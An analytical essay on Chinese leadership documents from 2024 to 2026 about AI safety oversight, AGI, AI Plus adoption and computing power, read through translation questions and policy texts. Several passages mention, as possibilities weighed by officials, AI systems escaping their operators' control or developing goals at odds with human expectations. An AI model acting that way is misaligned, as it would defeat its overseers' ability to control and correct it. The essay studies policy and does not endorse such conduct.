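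The official translators chose "safety" for AI, though they had written "cybersecurity" earlier in the same sentence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) pointed out that official translations of some earlier documents had used "security" for AI. The change is unlikely to be an accident, because the Party's own Institute of Party History and Literature translated the text, according to an edition of the CPC Central Committee's document. But it may only show that the institute knew the international term and used it because foreign readers would recognize it. Britain had held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023, which China attended.

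Not all Chinese scholars followed the official English translation in using "safety." The English title of Zhang and Li's (2025) paper on this clause, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, uses "security." Both work at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, and their paper appeared in a university journal's series on studying the plenum. They argued that the system would deal with AI's risks and also remove institutional constraints and release new sources of growth, a second benefit that the official English hardly suggests.

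The word 监管 combines supervision (监督) with management (管理), and can mean anything from watching an industry to licensing it. The full form is in the name of China's drug regulator, which decides whether companies may sell a medicine. "Oversight" is one of the milder translations. Sheehan preferred "supervision and regulation", as did the China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press. Item 51 also uses 监管 for biological hazards, but the official English there is "monitoring", so English readers cannot see that the Chinese text puts AI and biological hazards under the same kind of supervision.

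The clause may also cause confusion because its grammar allows two readings, depending on how the characters are grouped. 安全监管 is a familiar compound for the safety inspection of mines, factories and building sites, so a Chinese official might read the clause as "safety inspection for AI", an ordinary administrative task extended to a new industry. A foreign specialist might instead see "AI safety", the research field concerned with powerful systems that escape control.

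### Content, products or catastrophe

The main evidence for reading the clause as an extension of China's existing control over information is the decision's other AI passage, item 40. Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a report for the consultancy's clients, found that Beijing still took a "content-centric" approach to AI. Hutong argued that officials had been so successful at regulating the internet that they applied the same methods to AI, and that they found the political risk of unpredictable text easier to grasp than other dangers. This is convincing about item 40, but Hutong did not discuss the clause in item 51, so its conclusion about AI governance as a whole goes further than its evidence.

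Better support comes from Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, who explained to Xinhua on 12 August 2024 what the decision meant for his field. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and the misuse he wanted to prevent was leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property. Zhuang runs the agency with the most power over AI companies, and he listed no lethal risks. But he was speaking about the governance of cyberspace, so he would naturally name the risks he already regulates. His account is therefore better evidence of how the agency intended to use the decision than of what the Central Committee meant by it.

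A plainer interpretation is that the Party wants AI products and the infrastructure that uses them to be safe in the way medicines and factories should be. Most of item 51 concerns this kind of safety. It refers to a system for assigning responsibility for unsafe food and drugs, and to investigations that trace liability after workplace accidents. Similar arrangements for AI would cover a driverless bus that hits a pedestrian, or software that misjudges the load on a power grid. The familiar sense of 安全监管 fits this interpretation well, as does Zhang and Li's view that oversight can help growth, because companies and hospitals are more willing to buy products an inspector has approved.

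The decision never mentions AI products, which weakens this interpretation. China also has regulators for cars, medical devices and electricity, who could deal with AI in their own industries without a new system. The clause is about AI itself, which suggests someone thought the technology posed problems those regulators would miss.

Supporters of the third reading, that the leaders had catastrophic risks from advanced models in mind, rely mostly on the Party's books and articles explaining the decision. According to The Economist, the study guide for officials urges China to give up growth that comes "at the cost of sacrificing safety". It also states that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must always be controllable, and that regulation should come before the harm. Concordia AI's summary is similar and emphasizes "forward-looking prevention". The guide puts more weight on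 safety than the usual Party line does. Sheehan noted that Chinese advisers often quote a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

The most dramatic of these phrases is probably not new, however. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced nine months earlier, contains almost the same phrase, but there it is the *governance* of AI that bears on the fate of all humanity. Whoever wrote the guide would have known the initiative and had good reason to repeat it. A borrowed phrase can still express a real belief, but it is weaker evidence of one than a sentence written for the occasion. The call for regulation in advance is also inconclusive. Such regulation makes sense for irreversible harms, but China already required companies to register chatbots before release, mainly because of political content.

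An official explainer that accompanied the decision was less alarming. Sheehan reports that it covered AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the dangers that concern AI safety researchers. The State Council's 2017 AI plan lists the same three risks in nearly the same words. The explainer's list seems to be copied from that plan, which came out five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of new thinking about advanced models.

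The clearest but least authoritative evidence for the third reading is a later op-ed in the *People's Daily*. It discussed the risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to ensure the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models". Unlike the decision's clause, the op-ed names the technology. But its publication shows only that the Party's main newspaper found this interpretation acceptable, not that the Central Committee had voted for it.

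The study guide would be stronger evidence of Xi's views if he had worked on it himself. The Economist wrote that he "is said to have personally edited" it, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in her talk *AI Policy in China*, described the official study materials as co-edited by Xi and others on the Standing Committee. Other people do most of the work on such books. Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a partial translation of one study aid, records that teams compiled the book at two publishing houses, one under the Party's propaganda department and the other under its personnel department. A leader's name on the cover means that he approved of the contents in general, but not necessarily that he weighed each sentence about AI.

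Sheehan concluded that the leaders saw AI safety in the context of large-scale threats to the public, but that outsiders could not tell which threats. The wording supports no more than that. As written, item 51 would cover an epidemic started with AI's help, an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, or an AI system that escaped its operators' control, but fake news fits badly. Nothing in the clause shows that its drafters expected an AI system to escape, or that they had more in mind than the general idea that AI might one day cause an emergency.

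Sheehan had been more confident when the decision came out. In a thread that Bit Wise quoted, he called the language the "clearest indication" so far that AI safety concerns had reached the top leaders and that they meant to act. His more cautious article followed about a month later, after the explainer and the op-ed had suggested different readings.

### How a decision becomes work for ministries

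According to Hutong Research, which drew on Xi's explanation, the leadership formed a drafting group in November 2023, eight months before the plenum. Xi chaired it, and the vice-chairs were three other members of the Standing Committee: Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Wang Huning, the Party's chief theorist. Hutong considered Premier Li Qiang's absence from the group a major surprise and took it as a sign that his job was to carry out policy rather than shape it.

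For AI, the membership is more informative than the absence, because Cai chairs the Party commission above the internet regulator and Ding heads the one on science and technology. The men responsible for controlling AI companies and for supporting AI research therefore both supervised the text, and neither would have missed a new clause about AI. It remains unknown who proposed the clause, whether anyone objected, and whether an earlier draft named the risks more precisely.

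Once the Central Committee has adopted a decision, every organisation in the system has to study it and identify the parts that apply to it. At Beijing Institute of Technology, the reading for teaching staff in August 2024 contained the decision, the communique and Xi's explanation, followed by two interviews with the minister of education. The university does a good deal of AI research, but it emphasised education reform. Ministries also look for the sentences relevant to their own work.

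The ambiguity of the AI clause therefore also matters in practice inside China. The decision names no ministry to set up the oversight system, gives the system no powers or budget, and does not list what it should cover. Sheehan noted that several agencies were already competing to lead on AI governance, and each stood to gain from a different definition of 安全. The internet regulator could emphasize content and data, the industry ministry could emphasize products and standards, and the emergency services could emphasize disasters. A vague clause lets all of them start work before the leadership chooses among them, which may be why the drafters left it vague.

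The first results were also open to interpretation. In September 2024 a standards committee under the internet regulator published an AI Safety Governance Framework that included the possibility of AI competing with humans for control. The China Media Project presented the framework as clarifying what the plenum had meant. Concordia AI noted that the committee had issued it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, so the plenum may have sped it up without being its source. By early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, AI safety had also entered government plans for public safety and emergencies, the policy area where item 51 had placed it. Concordia AI was sure at the time that officials would carry out the clause, but not whether they would do so through a national AI law or new institutions.

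The decision does set a deadline of 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, for completing all of its roughly 300 reform measures. This helps because it keeps the clause in force, and somebody will eventually have to report that the system exists. But the same deadline applies to pension funds and cultural heritage, so the leaders had evidently not worked out how soon AI might become dangerous. Five years is an ordinary period for administrative reform but a long one in AI. By the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT had been out for less than four years. The clause does only moderately well on the fourth test set out earlier, whether policy follows from the diagnosis, because it has a deadline but no responsible body and no money.

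### What the Fourth Plenum and the five-year plan kept

The Fourth Plenum met in October 2025 to adopt recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Preparations again took most of a year. In his explanation, reprinted in a March 2026 study reader by the Party committee of the Fujian provincial drug administration, Xi said that the Politburo had decided the plenum's subject in January and set up a drafting group under him. This time Li Qiang was a vice-chair, along with the three men who had held that position in 2024. Li's return does not necessarily mean he had gained influence, since a plan for the economy needs the premier, who will have to carry it out.

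The recommendations devote much more space to AI than the 2024 decision did. They call for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies and a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. They call for carrying out AI Plus nationwide, with AI used in industry, culture, public services and social governance. The recommendations also repeat Xi's idea from April 2025 that AI should change how scientists do research.

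The recommendations' sentence on risk asks officials to strengthen AI governance (加强人工智能治理) and to improve the relevant laws, policies, rules for its use and ethical standards. It lists these four things in the same order and words as the readout of the April 2025 study session. But it omits what Xi asked for next in that readout, the three systems of monitoring, warning and response, which would require somebody to watch AI systems and intervene.

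There are good reasons not to make too much of this apparent retreat. Recommendations for a whole economy have to treat each subject briefly, and the passage in question is about building a digital China, where emergency response would be out of place. The recommendations also mention AI in their part on national security, which lists it with data, biology, nuclear technology, outer space, the deep sea and other emerging fields in which China should build up its capacity to protect itself.

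Item 51 in 2024 listed things that can hurt the public, such as bad food and industrial accidents. The 2025 national security passage includes several fields in which states compete, where the worry is as much that China will fall behind or come under attack as that the technology will fail. In that list, 安全 is closer to "security" than to "safety". Neither AI passage repeats the instruction to set up an oversight system, but the instruction did not lapse as a result, since its 2029 deadline falls within the new plan's period.

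The 2025 recommendations, like the 2024 plenum document, covered control of online content separately from AI governance. In the copy on the National Bureau of Statistics website, item 33, on socialist values, calls for strengthening the building and management of online content. The leaders' drafters thus treated propaganda and AI governance as separate subjects at both plenums, even though the same agency does much of the work on both. This counts against the view that "AI safety" was only a euphemism for censorship.

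The five-year plan itself, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, is more specific about the supply of AI than the recommendations were. It directs officials to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure". One contribution to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* interprets this as the central government taking back control over where data centres are built, after local governments and state companies had built many small, scattered ones. The plan also promotes public cloud services, which let organisations rent computing power from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei instead of running their own machines. According to state research institute figures quoted in the same contribution, about 28 percent of computing use in China is in the cloud, compared with around 60 percent in the United States.

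The leaders also set numerical targets for the spread of AI. Under the AI Plus policy, AI devices, agents and applications should reach 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and be everywhere by 2035. The German research institute MERICS considers these figures aspirations meant to guide officials and companies, and doubts that anyone could use them to measure performance. Even so, they set intermediate dates for using AI, while the 2024 oversight clause has only the general deadline, which gives ambitious local officials more reason to work on adoption first.

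### The July 2026 Politburo meeting and the Fifth Plenum

The next signal came from the Politburo's meeting on the economy on 30 July 2026, which called on officials to "improve the AI governance system". This phrase differs from the 2024 clause in two ways. First, "improve" implies that a system already exists, while in 2024 the Party still had to set one up. That may be accurate, because China had issued many rules and standards in the meantime, or "improve" may just be the verb that Party drafters use most. Second, "governance" is wider than "oversight", and the phrase omits 安全 ("safety" or "security"). Governance can include subsidies, technical standards, international diplomacy and the protection of workers, and at a meeting about the economy it probably included most of these. Officials could therefore follow the instruction without testing any models for dangerous abilities.

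However, the half-yearly economic meeting focuses on growth, employment and the property market, and its readout has little room for other topics. The leaders could easily have mentioned AI only as an industry, so their decision to add governance suggests they regarded governing AI as a current task for the government. The phrase doesn't show which problem they most wanted solved.

At the Fifth Plenum, from 26 to 29 October 2026, the Central Committee adopted a resolution on "full and rigorous Party self-governance", the Party's term for discipline, the fight against corruption and the loyalty of its members. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reviews the Politburo's work since the previous plenum. The review covers the economy, the rule of law, culture, the environment, national security, defence, Hong Kong, Taiwan and diplomacy, but does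 not mention AI.

It does not mention chips, energy or any other technology either, and it reduces a year of economic policy to a single phrase about high-quality development. The omission of AI therefore does not show that the leaders had lost interest in it or dropped the 2024 clause. This plenum was about Party discipline, and not repeating an earlier decision on reform did not cancel that decision.

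If the Politburo chose the subject as far in advance as it had for the Fourth Plenum, it did so around the beginning of 2026, so AI developments that spring and summer could not have affected the choice. Plenums on Party affairs are also a regular part of a Central Committee's five-year term. The choice is therefore weak evidence of how the leaders ranked discipline against AI.

The silence suggests that China's leaders did not see AI as an emergency that called for a public statement from the whole Central Committee that October. Leaders who believed that AI systems might escape control within a year or two could have added a paragraph to the communique, whatever the plenum's official subject. But they might have preferred to handle such a sensitive matter in a smaller group, in which case the communique probably would not mention it. Xi also gave an address at the plenum, and if *Qiushi*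 later publishes the full text, it could show that he discussed AI with the Central Committee.

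## What the leaders say AI can do and where it is heading

Xi Jinping usually describes AI as a "strategic technology" that leads a new scientific and industrial revolution. This description puts AI in a class with steam power and electricity, which changed every industry over several decades, and doesn't commit him to a view on whether machines will one day match people. Since 2023, he and his colleagues have also made a few statements that are more specific about what AI can do. Analysts disagree about whether Beijing expects AGI mostly because they interpret these statements differently.

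### "Explosive growth"

On 29 April 2025, four days after the Politburo's second study session on AI, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator that housed more than 100 companies working on large models. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) quoted him as saying that AI was "evolving rapidly and entering a phase of explosive growth", which is more vivid than any language in the study session's readout.

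The English versions differ on whether the explosive phase has begun. Premier Li Qiang repeated the remark at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Geopolitechs (2025) translates him as saying AI is "on the verge of" explosive growth. *Why did General Secretary Xi Jinping emphasize this "ecosystem"* (Chen, 2025) has AI "ushering in" explosive development. None of the three versions mentions a cause or end point for the growth. The remark is therefore not a reference to an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems will design better AI systems and progress will feed on itself. Xi was speaking at an incubator, and the remark fits a boom in products and companies just as well.

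However, he had probably heard of self-improving AI by then. During the visit he joined a discussion that, according to People's Daily Online, was about "the autonomous evolution of next-generation agents" (下一代智能体的自主进化). The article quotes only his encouragement to the young people there, so it doesn't show what he thought of the idea.

Li's speech went further than the April readout. He named large language models, multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text) and embodied intelligence, and said all three were evolving rapidly and making AI more capable. He also called AI a new engine of economic growth. The speech reflected knowledge of which parts of the field were advancing, but Li did not say what the models would be able to do next.

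### From general AI in 2023 to AGI in 2026

The readout of the Politburo's 28 April 2023 meeting on the economy told officials, in one sentence, to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence), create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* notes that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted this technology. *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* translates the whole passage, which is about building a modern industrial system. The sentence on AI comes directly after the part on electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids.

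Heide lists three translations of the term: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post chose the first. The state-run *Economic Daily* defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", a definition that, read generously, could cover ChatGPT. In a research note the same day, a Chinese brokerage defined it more strongly, as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. The brokerage then recommended that investors look at smart cars, homes and appliances.

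Local officials also used the term loosely. Within weeks the Beijing city government issued measures on "general AI" that mostly helped developers of large models get computing power and data. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of general AI, which drew more than 120 companies, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Human-level AI did not exist in 2023, so the organisers must have meant existing technology.

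The Politburo most likely meant systems like ChatGPT and their successors. Even so, the sentence went further than the 2018 study session, because it showed the leaders had noticed that a single model could now do many different tasks.

The same term is harder to dismiss in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated the draft plan as calling on China to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, although the Chinese term is much older.

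| Text | Wording | Context |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 (data-driven mathematical models and theory of general AI) | Research subjects |
| Politburo readout, April 2023 | 重视通用人工智能发展 (attach importance to the development of general AI) | Industrial policy |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 (explore new paths to general AI) | Embodied and brain-inspired systems |
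| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (explore development paths for general AI) | Multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence |

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian makes the best argument that the meaning has changed. The plan's next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) as a separate line of work. If 通用人工智能 meant only such models, then under the plan officials would have to look for a way to reach something they already had.

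Qian is right that the term now refers to AI beyond today's models, though not necessarily AI that matches people. The 2026 wording also nearly repeats the Beijing city government's from three years earlier, so the drafters could have written it without any new thinking about AGI. The word "explore" sets no date or target. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. One commenter argued that the old translation, "general-purpose artificial intelligence", was still better.

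### AI Plus and where AI's value comes from

The leaders have written far more about AI Plus, their policy of spreading AI through the economy. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* summarises the version in the government's 2025 work report, which aimed to combine China's digital capabilities with its manufacturing strength and huge market. In its opinions of August 2025, the State Council extended the policy to science, consumption, public administration and international cooperation. It encouraged "AI-native enterprises", companies built around AI from the start, and told scientists to speed up the use of large models in research. This instruction makes Xi's statement that AI should lead a paradigm shift in science somewhat more concrete.

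AI Plus is based on the assumption that most of AI's value comes from using it. A port can use AI to schedule its cranes better, and a hospital can use it to read scans faster, whoever built the model. A model eight months behind the American frontier may do such jobs about as well as the best one, so the lag does China little harm. In the Chinese readout of the April 2025 study session, Xi admitted to weaknesses in the core technologies needed to build AI. He then listed the country's advantages as abundant data, a complete industrial system, many settings in which to use AI and a vast market, all of which help a country use the technology.

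The policy is also based on the assumption that using AI improves it. In Qian's translation, the 2026 plan calls for "high-value application scenarios" to drive both the deployment and the improvement of models.

Both assumptions could fail if the best models gave their owners a lead that kept growing. According to Qian, many researchers at the leading American laboratories expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. An eight-month lag could then become impossible to close, and gains from uses such as crane scheduling would do little to make up for it. China's planners are not relying only on adoption, though. AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026) notes that the plan also supports research on new model architectures and core algorithms.

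Leaders can promote the adoption of AI and also expect it to have large effects. The Jamestown Foundation quotes the State Council's opinions as promising a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" and deep changes in the "relations of production". In Marxist theory, the productive forces are tools, skills and labour. The relations of production are who owns what and who works for whom, so changing them deeply would mean a different kind of economy. Taken literally, this is the largest claim about AI in any of the central documents. But the opinions' targets are for how widely people use AI devices and agents, and would suit a much more ordinary technology.

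Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026) that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries. Sheehan also said AI is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most.

### "They do not mention AGI, so they do not expect it"

This argument was common among Western analysts until recently. Its two stated premises are that China's leaders do not mention AGI and that leaders who expected AGI would mention it. An unstated premise is that China's leaders are one group with one view.

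The claim that China's leaders do not mention AGI fits the April 2025 readout, but it has been hard to defend in general since March 2026, when the term appeared in the country's main planning document. The mention is only half a sentence long, so one could still argue that the leaders put little emphasis on AGI.

The claim that the leaders would mention AGI if they expected it is even weaker. Leaders use readouts to tell officials what to do now, and an official in a provincial transport department can do nothing about AGI. Announcing a race for it might also bring tighter American export controls. Qian adds that Chinese researchers can work on the same things as American ones without using the same words. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training, and said the system had discovered more than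 100 new neural network designs in two days. Most American researchers would call this a step towards recursive self-improvement, but the institute presented it in terms of the state's AI Plus targets.

The leaders' silence is some evidence of what they expect. Leaders who expected AI to match human workers within a few years would probably change their plans for schools, jobs and pensions, which is hard to do in secret. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, puts youth unemployment in China at 19 percent. With unemployment that high, a government that wants AI agents almost everywhere by 2030 probably does not expect them to replace most junior office staff by then. This inference is uncertain because China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and the leaders may want machines to make up for a shortage of workers.

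Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* advises people to ask what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but neither man speaks for the Politburo.

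So the argument fails. The leaders have now mentioned AGI, but that doesn't prove they expect it. They have said that China should look for ways to build it, without saying when they think anyone will succeed.

### Adoption, permission or supremacy

In DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 study session, four specialists drew different conclusions from the same readout. Kristy Loke thought China saw its competition with the United States as one it could win through adoption, rather than as a race to an "elusive" AGI. Her best evidence was that after ChatGPT came out, the government worked on market reforms and wider access to computing power and data instead of putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

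Helen Toner saw few signs that the Politburo had updated its view of AI's opportunities and challenges, but she left open whether the leaders were playing down recent developments only for outsiders or in their own thinking too. Li mentioned language models three months later, and agents appeared in the 2026 plan, which makes it more likely that the leaders were playing down the developments only for outsiders.

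Johanna Costigan expected policymakers to support whatever people ended up calling AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. She disagreed with the common view that the Party would block AGI for fear of losing control of it. The 2026 clause supports her view because it gives researchers official permission to pursue AGI. It doesn't show that leaders expect AGI soon, since a government can permit research that it expects to take decades.

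Paul Triolo thought that the leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and that they increasingly believed the United States was racing to AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China. Xi said in the readout that China must gain a head start and win the advantage in AI. But the readout doesn't mention the United States or AGI, so Triolo inferred the fear of an American AGI from the export controls and the politics of the time.

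These views are more compatible than they look, because the leaders could allow work on AGI, doubt that it is near, compete mainly through adoption and still worry about what the Americans will do with a lead. But Loke and Triolo disagree about what Beijing would count as winning. Later documents support Loke's view, because the leaders have set numerical targets for adoption and none for reaching AGI.

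The Jamestown Foundation went further than any of the four and called AGI a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners. It argued convincingly that adoption and frontier research are parts of one strategy, and Xi asked for both in 2025. Its argument about AGI is weaker. It counts later references to "new generation" AI as including AGI because the 2017 plan listed general AI among its research subjects. By that standard, almost every official speech on AI since 2017 would be about AGI. The foundation also treats Wu Yongming's prediction as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but Wu was speaking as the head of a company that sells AI services.

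Qian's summary, that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (interested but not convinced), fits the texts best. She explains how the leaders could take AGI seriously without seeing much urgency. Many prominent Chinese scientists believe that human-level intelligence requires a body. They want to teach a model how the physical world behaves, put it in a robot, and let it learn from the results of its actions. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) likewise reports that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring embodied approaches to AGI. The embodied approach is slower than improving software, and it suits a country with many robot factories and too few advanced chips.

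Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in 2025, similarly thinks a machine with AGI would have to sense its surroundings, including the people in them, and adjust its behaviour as it acts. Qian cites Zheng's lecture as the most direct example of such ideas reaching the leadership, but the lecture is unpublished and Zheng may not have discussed them in it. The 2026 plan is better evidence, because it lists embodied AI just before AGI.

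Outside opinion had shifted a little by September 2026, when Thompson consulted a dozen experts and found people less certain that China was uninterested in AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told him that Chinese companies were more committed to AGI and recursive self-improvement than most people believed. Sheehan said that Americans judge each advance by whether it brings AGI closer, while China's political leaders do not take AGI as their starting point. VandeHei still described a government preoccupied with adoption and state control. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributed Chinese developers' pursuit of other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities.

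In November the blogger jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese AI companies had come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Most of the new evidence in these assessments is about companies. It shows that Chinese engineers are aiming for AGI and that the government has not stopped them, but it reveals little about what Xi expects.

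### After DeepSeek and in 2026

DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 changed how the leaders spoke about China more than how they spoke about AI itself. In April 2025 Xi was more confident about the country's progress, and his remark about explosive growth was new in tone. But officials had made large claims about AI before. In the summer of 2023 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, suggested that ChatGPT would bring about a "new industrial revolution", according to a CSIS summary. Li's list of technologies in July 2025 was a clearer change, although no evidence links it specifically to DeepSeek.

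The language changed more in 2026. By VandeHei's count, the new Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one. The increase shows how much space AI now gets in economic policy, but it isn't evidence of a new idea of what AI is. AI News points out that the plan's section on strategic science still groups AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and energy. The distinction between large models and AGI is more informative than the count.

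Officials also became prouder of Chinese models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, presented the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 as evidence of national strength. It opened by asking how humans should live with machines that "begin to think". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would suggest that the government sees these models as more than ordinary software, though it may want to protect a commercial advantage as much as a dangerous capability.

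Two statements from the autumn mention more advanced AI, and the second deserves much more weight. In September the foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to President Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). This was a polite response to an American choice of words. In November the Party journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发). Some Chinese readers understand the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, but the warning makes sense only if the editors think such AI could exist. Xi's phrase about explosive growth had not implied that much.

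### How the statements do on the four tests

When they discuss what AI can do, the leaders now name the relevant technology. The April 2025 readout did not name it, but Li's speech and the Five-Year Plan both refer to specific kinds of AI.

The leaders do less well at describing where AI is heading. "Explosive growth" fairly describes a frontier that has kept advancing quickly since 2025, but they rarely say what work AI will take over that it cannot do yet. Scientific research is the main exception, but even there Xi promised faster breakthroughs without saying which parts of a scientist's job AI would do. The AI Plus targets measure how many people and organisations use AI, not how much it can do for them. A provincial official who read all these texts would learn that AI is improving fast and that he should use it, but not that an agent he buys this year may be obsolete by next year, or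 that its successor may do work he now gives to a whole department.

The third test is whether speakers distinguish between kinds of risk. For capabilities, the equivalent is whether they distinguish what AI does today from what it might do later. The 2026 plan does this briefly when it directs officials to promote large models and to explore AGI.

The leaders believe AI is useful across the economy, and they have turned that belief into policy, with instructions to every ministry and dates up to 2035. Their interest in AGI has produced only half a sentence, with no target, deadline or responsible body. They might well write such a plan if they thought AGI was a worthwhile research goal with no known date. It would be a strange plan if they expected AGI before 2030, unless most of the preparation is secret.

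## What the leaders' words imply about scaling and computing power

Leaders who expected AGI before 2030 would probably want as much computing power as they could get. Xi Jinping has asked for better chips and more computing infrastructure, but he could want both without believing they make AI more capable. He might want to free China from foreign suppliers, or to have enough machines to run the AI his government is spreading through the economy.

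### What a sound view of scaling includes in 2026

More computing power still improves models, but better methods have recently mattered more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, published figures on how the company's models have improved since 2023. Within hours, Chinese readers could find the details in the technology outlet 机器之心's article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models, has dominated the growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

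A training run of that size is large, but possible for a big Chinese company. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip ran at 40 percent of that speed, roughly 30,000 of them could finish the run in 100 days.

OpenAI's models have become much more capable with hardly any improvement in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The figures below come from 机器之心. A lower loss means better prediction. The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

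| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone who looked only at pretraining would rank GPT-4.5 above o3. They would miss large-scale reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving tasks. This training also uses a lot of computing power, so the table shows only that developers now use computing power in more ways, not that it has stopped mattering.

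AI research also depends on computing power. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource, because laboratories need it for experiments and for generating training data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers without computing power cannot test which of their ideas work. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By that formula, a laboratory with the same staff but half the computing power would progress about 27 percent more slowly, and one with a tenth of it about 65 percent more slowly. The formula is only one way to model research, but it shows why algorithmic progress isn't an easy substitute for chips.

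AI also needs computing power whenever people use it. A government that wants AI agents almost everywhere by 2030 will therefore need a great many chips, even if it thinks models are already good enough.

A leader who understood this would worry more about whether Chinese laboratories can test as many ideas as American ones while serving their users than about whether China can assemble enough chips for one big training run.

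### Chips and software in the April 2025 readout

Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on "mastering core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software" (CSET translation). He wanted China to build its own system of AI hardware and software, with parts that work together and no reliance on foreign suppliers. Foundational software sits between a chip and an AI model, and includes operating systems and the tools programmers use to run their code on the chip. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's tools, so a Chinese chip as fast as Nvidia's would still be hard to sell without good software of its own.

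The sentence could mean either that Xi wants chips because he thinks computing power makes AI more capable, or that he fears depending on suppliers that a foreign government can cut off.

Xi's wording suggests a fear of depending on foreign technology more than a belief in scaling. He asked for a system that China controls, and said nothing about how large or fast it should be. He listed software alongside chips, which fits a worry about foreign control because American companies dominate both. He already wanted key technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" in 2018, two years before GPT-3 showed what scaling could do, so the demand cannot have begun with large language models.

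Just before this, Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, which fits Kaplan's account of recent progress quite well. But Chinese leaders ask for breakthroughs in basic theory in most sciences, so Xi may have been right about AI for reasons that have little to do with AI specifically.

Xi mentioned computing infrastructure only in the next paragraph, after China's data, factories and markets. He asked officials to 统筹推进 its construction, which CSET translates as "make overall plans to advance" and Sinocism as "coordinate". In the same sentence he called for more data sharing. The placement suggests that the drafters saw data centres mainly as infrastructure for industry, like roads or power lines, and chips as a technology that China had not yet mastered. Someone who believed in scaling would more likely have discussed the two together, because the chips determine what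 the data centres can do.

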